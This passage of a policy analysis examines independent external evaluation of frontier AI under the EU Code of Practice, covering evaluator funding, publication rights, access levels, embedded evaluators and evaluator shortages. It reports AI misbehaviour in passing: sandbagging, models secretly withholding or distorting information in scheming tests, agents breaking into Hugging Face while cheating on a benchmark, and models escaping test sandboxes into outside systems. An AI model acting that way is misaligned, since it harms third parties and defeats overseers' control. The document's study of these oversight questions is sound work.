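Meta's trust protects individual members from dismissal by the company, but Meta could let the whole board run short of money. A fund for AI evaluators would have the same weakness if providers could stop contributing after a bad year. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for funding mechanisms that give evaluators confidence they will keep their funding after reaching unflattering conclusions. Voluntary contributions could hardly guarantee that. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a document at the White House that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but NPR reported that the steps in it are voluntary.

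Some people who propose these remedies would gain from them. *Key Institutional Considerations* was written by people whose organisations could receive money from such a fund, and several signatories of the Forum's letter run evaluation organisations. This is a reason to scrutinise their arguments for more evaluation. It is less of a reason to scrutinise their conditions on independence, which would lose evaluators some business.

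The results from Gujarat are a reason not to adopt a pooled fund without back-checks. A fund that paid careless evaluators as much as careful ones would remove the pressure to please providers, but it would not reward good work. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes that an oversight body re-examine some randomly chosen evaluations, along with those that have serious consequences or prompt credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to pay for new analysis or tests.

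No such body exists yet for AI. In the meantime, a provider could agree a fixed fee due whatever the result, let someone else choose the evaluator from the candidates, and pay a second evaluator to repeat a sample of the tests. This would reproduce much of the Gujarat arrangement, except that the provider would still pay the evaluators directly.

### Who controls publication

An evaluator can be free to reach its own conclusions but unable to share them. The definition of "independent external" covers conclusions and recommendations but does not mention publication. The Code deals with publication in two other places, which apply to different evaluators.

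Measure 7.4 covers evaluators who test a model under Appendix 3.5, normally before release. The provider must include any available reports from them in its Model Report, for example by linking to them. In doing so, it must respect existing confidentiality obligations and let the evaluators "maintain control over the publication of their findings". Including a report does not mean that the provider endorses it.

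The Model Report goes to the AI Office, not to the public. Measure 7.4 stops the provider from taking over the decision to publish, but it preserves any confidentiality terms the evaluator has already accepted. An evaluator whose contract requires the provider's consent to publish would therefore struggle to rely on the measure. It could argue that this veto amounts to control over its conclusions, but the wording does not clearly support that. The provider also has to include only available reports, so if an evaluator gives its findings in a meeting and never writes them down, there is no report to include.

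Measure 3.5 is more specific. It covers the evaluators who receive free access to a model once it is on the market. The provider must not take "any legal or technical retaliation" against them for their testing or for publishing what they find. A lawsuit would be legal retaliation, and blocking an evaluator's account would presumably be technical retaliation. To keep this protection, evaluators must meet five conditions:

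- They do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the provider expressly allows it.
- They do not intentionally access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they come across such data, they collect only what is necessary, do not spread it, and delete it as soon as the law allows.
- They do not deliberately do anything with the access that would seriously endanger the public.
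- They do not use their findings to threaten the provider, its users or others. Disclosure under a policy and timeline agreed in advance does not count as a threat.
- They follow the provider's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure must not let the provider delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. If an evaluator reported a flaw on Monday 5 October 2026, the period would end on 16 November, leaving aside public holidays. The provider may take longer only in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the systemic risk. This exception is reasonable when the finding is a way to make a model explain how to produce a nerve agent. But the Code does not provide for anyone else to approve the extra time, so a provider could use the exception to delay findings that are merely embarrassing.

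| | Evaluators under Appendix 3.5 (normally before release) | Evaluators with access under Measure 3.5 (after release) |
|---|---|---|
| Must be independent of the provider | Yes | Yes |
| Report goes into the Model Report | Yes, if available and confidentiality allows | No such rule |
| Control over publication | Measure 7.4, subject to confidentiality terms | Freedom to publish under the conditions above |
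| Limit on delay | None stated | 30 business days, with exceptions |
| Ban on legal or technical retaliation | None stated | Yes |

Evaluators whom a provider appoints before release thus have weaker written protection than outsiders who apply for access later. The appointed evaluators may see an unreleased model and trade secrets, which is a reason for some difference, but it does not explain why a provider should be free to sue them over an honest finding or to delay publication indefinitely after the model is on sale.

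External evaluators might get some help from Measure 8.3, which concerns the provider's internal culture. One of its examples of a healthy risk culture is that the provider does not retaliate in any form against people who tell the authorities what they learned about systemic risks while working for the provider. An evaluator under contract seems to fit this description. However, the Code presents this as an indicator of good practice, not as a separate ban, and it would be difficult to use against a provider that hires someone else next time. Measure 3.5 does not clearly cover that case either, because declining to offer a new contract is neither legal nor technical retaliation.

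The AI Evaluator Forum's terms for embedded evaluators would fill most of these gaps. The company could remove material from a report only temporarily, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The company would also limit its confidentiality agreements and let evaluators speak directly to its board. *Key Institutional Considerations* reports that tensions over publication have already arisen since Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed evaluators. An appointed evaluator should therefore settle its right to publish before it starts work. At a minimum, its contract could adopt the 30-day limit and the ban on retaliation from Measure 3.5, and allow it to send its full report directly to the AI Office.

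## Access, time and security for evaluators

A right to publish is of little use to evaluators who had too little access to a model to find anything worth publishing. Ecologists working on a motorway report rarely have this problem, because they can usually walk the route, put out bat detectors and compare their counts with public records. The EIA Directive also requires Member States to ensure, where necessary, that authorities share relevant information with the developer. Villagers who distrust the report can hire another ecologist to survey much of the same countryside. By contrast, an outsider can normally examine an unreleased AI model only if the provider agrees, and the provider then decides which version they test, which tools they use and how many days they have.

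### What Appendix 3.4 promises

Appendix 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists what a provider must give the teams that test its model, and Appendix 3.5 extends the list to independent external evaluators. They must receive:

- adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, its internal signals, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- information such as the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation), relevant training data, test sets and the results of past evaluations;
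- enough time, with at least 20 business days as the Code's example;
- enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and engineering help.

"As appropriate" seems to cover both the internal signals and the version with the fewest safeguards, so a provider could argue that a particular test needs neither. But Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to match a user who knows how to get round the safeguards, and a provider that gave them only the fully protected version would have to explain how they could do that.

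Providers must also not undermine an outside test by storing or analysing its inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' express permission. A provider that kept the inputs could train its next model to pass the same test.

### How thin access hides a dangerous capability

Suppose a new model could give an amateur real help with a biological weapon, and the small biosecurity laboratory from the earlier examples has to discover this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls a test result a false negative when the test misses a capability the model has. Leaving out any item on the Code's list could cause a false negative.

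Testing a model only with its safeguards on can understate its abilities. For example, a model might be able to answer 70 of a laboratory's 100 hardest questions, while its safeguards block 60 of those answers. A laboratory that can test only the protected version would record a score of 10 percent. If someone finds a way around the safeguards a week after release, the relevant score is 70 percent. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that the American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), often receives models with reduced or removed safeguards so that it can look for national security risks.

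Internal signals help with capabilities that appear only occasionally. The model might give one crucial fact in 2 percent of its answers. If the laboratory asks 20 times, it has a 67 percent chance (0.98^20) of never seeing the fact. Someone who asks 200 times has a 98 percent chance of seeing it at least once, although they would still have to recognise it.

A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit, which software can convert into a probability. If the crucial fact consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the probability of the whole answer is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. The laboratory can calculate this without running the model repeatedly until it produces the answer. The method works best for short answers with only one correct wording.

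Two other internal signals are activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and gradients, which measure how small changes to the input or the parameters would affect the output. Evaluators can use both to search systematically for weaknesses.

The laboratory cannot tell from wrong answers alone whether the model is ignorant or sandbagging, but the chain of thought might show that the model worked out the right answer before giving a wrong one. METR could not settle this question when it tested OpenAI's o3. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging" and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results.

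Reasoning traces also matter when results are good. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models covertly work against their developers, trained a version of o3 to reason about a set of rules against such behaviour before acting. The share of tests in which the model secretly withheld or distorted information fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. OpenAI cautioned that the model might have become better at recognising tests, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. An evaluator who saw only the model's actions would have no good way to check this.

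Missing background information can be just as misleading. A model may refuse to discuss a virus because of a line in the system prompt, which a different user could change. If the model scored 60 percent in the provider's own tests with a search tool and 20 percent in the laboratory's tests without one, the laboratory could use the provider's results to identify the missing tool. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once assured METR that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That helps somewhat, but METR could not learn from it how the two sets of tests differed.

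Evaluators benefit from knowing about the training data because a provider may have removed papers on dangerous pathogens. The model's low score would then accurately reflect what it knows, but anyone able to train it further might restore the missing knowledge. An evaluator who knew about the removal could test this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on selected material.

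Evaluators with too little time cannot correct their mistakes. On the fourth day of testing, an evaluator might discover that its software had cut off every long answer. It could fix the software and repeat the test if it had 20 business days, but probably not if it had five. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities, and they found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had about a week.

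*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that an American executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that gives the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. If those are calendar days, they include about 21 business days, so the American maximum is roughly as long as the European example of a minimum.

Computing power has become more important now that evaluators test agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, reports that testing several agents on one cybersecurity benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits. If an agent completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of four, an evaluator who can afford only one attempt has a 75 percent chance of seeing it fail. With five attempts, the chance that all of them fail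 is about 24 percent.

The provider's engineers can help evaluators with faults that outsiders cannot see. For example, a limit on the provider's servers might interrupt every task after an hour, and the scoring software would count each interruption as a failure. The engineers could find the cause quickly.

Giving evaluators more of one resource does not always make up for a lack of another. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Evaluators who can only send prompts would struggle to find one even with the complete training data. But access to log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) can partly make up for a short test, because evaluators need fewer samples. Better access also benefits the provider, because evaluators who can repeat tests and see the context are less likely to overstate a danger.

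### A proposal for what "appropriate" means

Under the Code, appropriate measures may be best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative than either. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each of these standards. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and some ability to fine-tune it, and white-box access makes the internals fully available. Each level in the table includes the one before it.

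| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Model | Black-box, with chain of thought, versions from different stages of training, a version without refusals, and safety filters on or off | Grey-box, with fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model selects tokens, and the filters' responses | White-box, with all activations, gradients and logits, freer fine-tuning, and direct access to the filters |
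| Information | System prompt, tools, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Settings used when the model runs, and a detailed description of internal test methods | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models with significantly greater capabilities | Very large advances, or releases that depend on the test result |

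Charnock and colleagues consider Level 1 the minimum under the Code and Level 2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. Their evidence for Level 2 is that companies have already provided its main elements at different times. For example, OpenAI has offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have shown British and American government testers the design and known weaknesses of their safeguards. A provider that calls such access impossible would have to explain why it is no longer possible.

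The case for Level 1 as a sufficient minimum is weaker because Level 1 does not include fine-tuning. Appendix 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation and names fine-tuning as an example. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, evaluators who cannot fine-tune it can test less than a customer could. Charnock and colleagues themselves warn that following best practice is not necessarily enough to comply with the Code.

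The levels have no legal force, and they rest on public information about what companies provide, which may be incomplete. They will also become outdated quickly. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues placed white-box access at Level 3 because no outside evaluator had piloted it on a closed model. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that in November OpenAI agreed to let researchers from Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. If such access becomes common, part of Level 3 will belong in Level 2.

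### What outsiders received in 2026

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an online interface shortly before release. In 2026, a few also began to examine the companies' internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two such projects, and *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (Soni and Mehraj, Reuters) describes another. The information on Britain's testers comes from *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express). The table includes one case from 2025 for comparison.

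| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research and UK AISI, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model before release | Less than a week |
| METR, March 2026 | Part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents | One person, who tried to defeat the monitoring | Three weeks |
| METR and Redwood Research, July and August 2026 | OpenAI agents that attacked another company | On site, but without queries to the model involved or direct access to the relevant infrastructure data | Six days |
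| METR and Redwood Research, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | OpenAI's internal monitoring system | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | 16 business days |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Risks and safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Voluntary agreement that covers access before release | Not announced |
| UK AISI, as of September 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | None | None |
| Apollo Research, agreed in November 2026 | Whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Four months |

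The reviews of monitoring systems would probably not satisfy Appendix 3.5 by themselves, because they show whether a company would notice an agent misbehaving, while the appendix requires evaluations of the model for each systemic risk. The table includes no documented test for biological or chemical risk.

Access can also be uncertain, as the two British entries show. According to UK AISI, Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. A European evaluator may therefore need the cooperation of a foreign government as well as that of the provider.

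Anyone judging an evaluation should ask for the terms in this table before reading the results. Providers already have to describe in the Model Report the access and resources they gave evaluators, so the AI Office should be able to see more than the public can.

### The cost to security

Providers have good reasons to be careful about access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could use log-probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, or prepare a cyberattack using a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Leaked notes about weaknesses in the safeguards would help attackers. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

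Most of these risks depend on how the provider gives access. Evaluators can use many grey-box and white-box methods through an interface while the parameters stay on the provider's servers. The provider can create accounts that expire, record who opened which file, and show each person only what they need, a principle known as least privilege that Apollo Research also applies internally. For very sensitive material, evaluators can work on the provider's premises. In OpenAI's summer pilot, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. Both were accompanied on site and used company devices that never left the building.

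These precautions take up the time of the provider's staff, who have to set up the systems and supervise the visitors. The provider can reduce this burden by using standard terms and appointing one person to coordinate the work.

The Code also requires background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased parameters or the systems that control them. This rule still applies despite the duty to give evaluators access, so a provider can check a white-box evaluator's background. However, it could not use the rule to justify the same check on someone who only sends prompts.

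### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, tests of AI models also harmed uninvolved organisations. OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, then entered outside organisations' real systems. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, neither developer intended these intrusions. METR and Redwood documented the OpenAI case, and METR began to investigate the Anthropic case.

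The security requirement in Appendix 3.5 is best read as covering the isolation of test environments as well as passwords, encryption and secrecy. The audit firm in the earlier example might do well on the last three and still connect a test environment to the internet by mistake. The Code mentions sandboxes, which are closed environments for running software, mainly as a way to stop a model from copying itself out of the company.

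The danger may be greater when a provider and an outside firm run a test together, because each can assume that the other has closed the connection. For any test of hacking ability, a sensible protocol would include the following:

- Someone who did not build the test environment checks before each run that it cannot reach outside systems.
- The contract names the systems the model may attack and the party responsible for isolating them.
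- A person or a reliable automatic system watches the run and can stop it at once.
- The evaluator keeps complete records and knows whom to warn if the model gets out.

Monitoring the run can conflict with the rule against storing or analysing an evaluator's test data. The evaluator could resolve this by expressly permitting the provider to do limited monitoring. For example, the provider might watch network connections without reading the questions or scoring the answers.

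Records are also useful only if someone can review them. The Hugging Face attack left investigators with so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes as often unreliable. An evaluator planning a test with hundreds of agents should decide beforehand how people will check what the agents did.

### Why evaluators want to work inside the companies

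Full access to a model does not show evaluators how the company uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a provider uses a new model internally, long before release. The danger then depends partly on whether the company's monitors cover all of the model's work and how staff respond to warnings. Apollo considers the Hugging Face attack an example, because it happened too early in development for a test of the final version to catch it.

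Embedded evaluation is supposed to fill this gap. The European Commission defines it as evaluation in which evaluators have employee-like access to internal models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out what such a team could check. A provider should be able to show that:

1. training did not reward the model for subverting its developers;
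2. strong tests find no tendency to do so;
3. the model never attempted it during internal use;
4. the provider would detect reasoning about it.

Evaluators need records of the training and of what it rewarded to check the first claim, and logs of the model's work inside the company to check the third. An outsider who can only use the finished model through an online interface has neither, however long the test lasts.

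The AI Evaluator Forum was one of several groups that proposed conditions in September 2026. Besides its rules on independence and publication, it wants evaluators to have access to the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and to be able to talk to staff privately and frankly. The only exceptions would protect sensitive data of customers and other third parties. The Forum also asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and to let them report where they disagree.

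GovAI, a research organisation, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* on 21 September. The paper recommends starting with monitoring of internal agents, controls on what those agents may do, and alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. Evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They could ask for any further information, and a company that refused would have to give them a specific reason. A senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board or, if that failed, to a government body.

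Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators need enough resources and that their findings must influence development decisions. Apollo does this work, so it has an interest in the idea. Still, METR's pilot at Anthropic, in which a single embedded evaluator found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in three weeks, is some evidence that embedded evaluation can succeed.

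*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* is more sceptical, and warns that evaluation inside the companies, on their terms, could narrow the field to questions that matter to developers. The Forum partly agrees, and describes embedding as a complement to broader access for independent researchers.

### From the September promises to the contracts

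On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators whether or not other companies did the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon also promised evaluators access like that of employees. Both promises were voluntary and did not settle the details.

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide reports that the evaluators should be able to observe training, speak to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. Anthropic will pay for this work directly, but it has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture announced a partnership in December 2025 and have run a joint business group since then, which is hard to reconcile with the Forum's condition that embedded evaluators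 have no other significant business with the company.

In October, Anthropic also gave six METR researchers employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security specialists disagreed about the value of this access. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security hoped it would become standard. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people can find real faults, as one person did in March, but a clean report from them cannot show that the parts they had no time to examine are safe.

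OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, another evaluation organisation. Apollo is to send six researchers for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, these researchers can examine relevant code, data sets and training-run results, including available reasoning traces and rewards. This is much more access than evaluators usually get through an online interface, and it matches the evidence needed for Apollo's four claims.

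The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. It also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

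OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. That conclusion seems right, since few employees need approval to talk to a colleague about their work.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whichever account is correct, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, so a contract should state which conversations with evaluators it permits and protect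 the employees who take part.

### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

The more of a company's secrets evaluators see, the more they know that the company wants to keep out of a report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Both companies had publicly supported editorial independence the month before. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position towards some evaluators.

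Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it does not seek approval over full reports but redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

These answers leave a practical difficulty, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of a risk. For example, the number of agents that a monitoring system misses might interest a competitor and a regulator equally. In its summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected more openness in future.

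Apollo's later terms are better. It will publish two reports, and it can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But it cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would know that something is missing but not how serious it is.

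### The AI Office's questions for January 2027

The AI Office has taken up the subject in a call for experts dated 27 November 2026. It plans an online workshop in January 2027 and will select participants on the basis of the proposals they submit. The European Commission lists questions on three subjects:

- **Qualifications:** Which criteria should apply to embedded evaluators in addition to those for other outside evaluators? How should confidential past work count, and should a regulator grade evaluators publicly?
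- **Access:** Should evaluators see internal-only models, training data, logs, monitoring systems and incident records, and hear in advance about new training methods? How long should they stay, and who settles disputes when they want to widen their investigation?
- **Transparency:** What may evaluators publish about their terms, the access they received and the access the provider refused? On what grounds and for how long may a provider redact or delay a report?

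The workshop may also consider cooling-off periods, rotation and which risks embedded evaluators are least able to assess. The call does not create a duty to embed evaluators. But if the AI Office comes to regard embedded evaluation as the state of the art for loss of control, a provider that offers only an online interface may find it harder to argue that this access is adequate.

Apollo's work at OpenAI concerns models that subvert their developers, a risk that falls under loss of control. A signatory with a similar embedded team would still need outside evaluations for the other three compulsory risks, unless an exception applied.

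## What happens when qualified evaluators are scarce

Apollo's six researchers will spend four months at OpenAI studying one risk, during which they can't test another company's model. Few organisations do this work, so sooner or later a provider will fail to find a qualified evaluator. The Code lets such a provider release its model without an outside evaluation, but only under certain conditions. A reviewer should know these conditions well, because a provider that would rather avoid outsiders could try to meet them only formally.

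### What the exemption requires

To rely on the exemption, a provider must do four things:

- start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days;
- promptly notify the evaluators it has identified;
- allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable;
- if no outside evaluator took part at all, explain in the Model Report how it met the conditions.

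The Code does not define "early", but a search is only useful if it leaves time for a contract and about 20 business days of testing. The Code also doesn't specify what the provider must notify evaluators about. The most natural reading is that the provider must approach the candidates it knows of, soon enough for them to free up staff. Under that reading, posting a notice on its website and waiting would not be enough.

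The exemption depends on whether the provider fails to appoint an evaluator, which is easier to show than that none exists. During drafting, the technology-policy think tank interface proposed exempting only providers that could not find a qualified assessor in a four-week search. The Code's final wording sets the same period, twenty business days, but is looser. A provider that finds three qualified evaluators but cannot agree terms with any of them might be exempt under the Code, though not under the think tank's proposal. The AI Office would have to judge whether the terms were reasonable.

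The allowance for uncertainty is the condition most likely to constrain the provider. For example, a provider might release a model only if it scores below 50 percent on a set of hard biology questions, and its normal safety margin of 5 points lowers that limit to 45. Its own team measures 42 percent, which passes. But on its last three models, outside evaluators scored 4, 6 and 8 points higher than its own team because they were better at elicitation. Adding the average difference of 6 points gives 48 percent, which is over the limit. The provider would then have to delay the release, strengthen its safeguards or limit what the model can do. If a Model Report mentions the uncertainty but the provider has changed neither its estimate nor its margin, the AI Office should ask how the provider allowed for it.

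The exemption covers one full risk assessment, so the provider has to search again for the next one, when evaluators who were previously busy may be available.

### Searches that fail on paper

Suppose a provider publishes a call for evaluators on 1 September 2026, closes it 20 business days later on 28 September, and plans to release the model on 6 October. An evaluator appointed on 29 September would have five business days to test the model, a quarter of the time in the Code's example. Although the call was as long as the Code suggests, every serious candidate declines, and the provider reports a failed search.

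Poor terms can also deter qualified evaluators. If a four-person team works for six weeks at a full cost of €3,000 per person per week, the staff cost is €72,000. Few evaluators could accept an offer of €20,000, and good ones would probably also refuse unlimited liability or a provider's veto over publication. A call for evaluators can also be too narrow. Requiring previous work with the provider's own models, for example, would exclude almost everyone the provider has not already hired.

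| Fault in the search | Why candidates drop out | Records that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Late start | They have too little time to test | Dates of the call, the planned release and the provider's notice to the Commission about the computing threshold |
| Narrow call | Few see it or meet its conditions | Text of the call, places of publication, list of organisations contacted |
| Excessive demands | The provider rejects people who meet the Code's criteria | Score sheets and reasons for each rejection |
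| Poor terms | They would lose money or their freedom to publish | Draft contracts, fee offers, candidates' replies |
| One contract for all four risks | Specialists cannot bid | Text of the call, offers to test a single risk |
| Slow replies | Their staff take other work | Dated correspondence |

The provider must notify the Commission about the computing threshold, so the Commission already has one of these dates. A call that opens five months after that notice is probably not early.

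Most of the other records are in the provider's files, and the AI Office can ask for them. According to Mondaq, a formal request must set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A provider that left out emails in which evaluators asked for more time would run a considerable risk. The AI Office could also ask the organisations from its July workshop whether they heard of the call and, if so, why they didn't apply.

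Companies that build a general-purpose model into their own products have a right to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, and Mondaq expects this right to become more important. Evaluators as such do not have this right, but an evaluator that a provider had turned away could still write to the AI Office.

No signatory appears to have published a call of this kind, and none is publicly known to have relied on the exemption. That is weak evidence about how often providers use it, because they justify its use in the Model Report, which is not public. Any summary they have to publish need not mention a failed search. The AI Office could publish a yearly count of exemptions for each risk, without naming anyone, so that evaluators could see where they were needed.

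### Counting the evaluators

Estimates of how many evaluators there are depend heavily on who counts as one. CNBC describes a handful of small, mostly non-profit groups and names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The AI Office reported more than 70 organisations at its workshop in December 2024. But according to the European Commission, the AI Office's Network of Evaluators brings together research institutions, industry and public bodies. Not all of them would test a model for a provider.

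The 20 organisations that the AI Office selected for its July 2026 workshop are a better indication of how many qualified evaluators exist, but not a full count, because an organisation could qualify through its publications and good evaluators may not have applied. The European Commission's public account of the workshop does not break the number down by risk.

Governments also have evaluators. *The EU’s Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) lists the members of the international network of public AI institutes as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. These institutes have their own priorities, a provider cannot simply hire them, and some may not be able to run a full test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined the network's three published joint testing exercises and found that the institutes leading each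 exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from annotating data to designing tasks, but the published record does not show it running a model.

The field of independent AI evaluation was very small at first but has grown. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported in March 2024 that METR had 20 employees and was the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies. In November 2026, OpenAI alone signed agreements with four organisations.

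### A worked estimate of the shortage

Demand depends on four numbers that no one knows exactly. The Code's drafters expected 5 to 15 providers to have these duties. The other figures in the table are assumptions. "Assessments" is the number of full risk assessments per provider per year that require outside tests, and a "team-week" is one week's work by a team of four. Each test includes 20 business days of testing, plus time for preparation and writing.

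| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Assessments per provider | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Risks per assessment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tests per year | 40 | 120 | 240 |
| Team-weeks per test | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| **Team-weeks needed** | **200** | **720** | **1,920** |

The supply estimate assumes that 12 of the 20 workshop organisations meet the Code's criteria and that each has two teams. It allows each team 20 weeks a year for providers, because evaluators also do research, develop new tests and work for governments. That gives 12 × 2 × 20 = 480 team-weeks a year, which is more than twice the low estimate of demand, two thirds of the middle one and a quarter of the high one.

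The total makes the middle case look better than it is, because a team that tests for loss of control usually cannot test for biological weapons. The best-known groups, such as METR and Apollo, mostly study whether models escape or subvert human control. The next table therefore assigns half of the 24 teams to that risk and divides the rest among the other risks by guesswork.

| Risk | Teams | Tests they can do | Tests needed |
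|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 12 | 40 | 30 |
| Cyber offence | 6 | 20 | 30 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 4 | 13 | 30 |
| Harmful manipulation | 2 | 6 | 30 |

The 480 team-weeks would cover 80 of the 120 tests if every team could run every test. With this division, evaluators complete only 69, and some loss-of-control teams have nothing to do. Providers would have to report failed searches for qualified evaluators for the other 51 tests, which are mostly for manipulation and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

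If half of the assessments fell under the exception for similarly safe models, providers would need 60 tests, 15 for each risk. They would have enough teams for loss of control and cyber offence, but would still be two tests short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and nine short for manipulation. A shortage in those two areas is more plausible than a general one. This result depends on how the teams are divided among the risks, and a survey of evaluators could easily change it.

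Embedded evaluation draws on the same staff. Apollo's six researchers are equivalent to one and a half four-person teams, so the four-month OpenAI project (about 17 weeks) takes about 26 team-weeks, enough for about four ordinary tests. The annual totals also don't show peaks in demand. If three providers release models in the same month, an evaluator's spare capacity from the spring doesn't help the third provider.

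### Why there are so few

The tests themselves are not very expensive, although a lack of money is the usual explanation for the shortage of evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model" and asked who would pay for their work. Koivula and Tlaie call evaluators' current funding brittle. But at €72,000 per test, staff for all 120 tests in the middle case would cost about €8.6 million a year. Even if evaluators had to double their pay to compete with AI companies, the total would be around €17 million, or €1.7 million for each of ten providers, which is far below the maximum fine under the AI Act.

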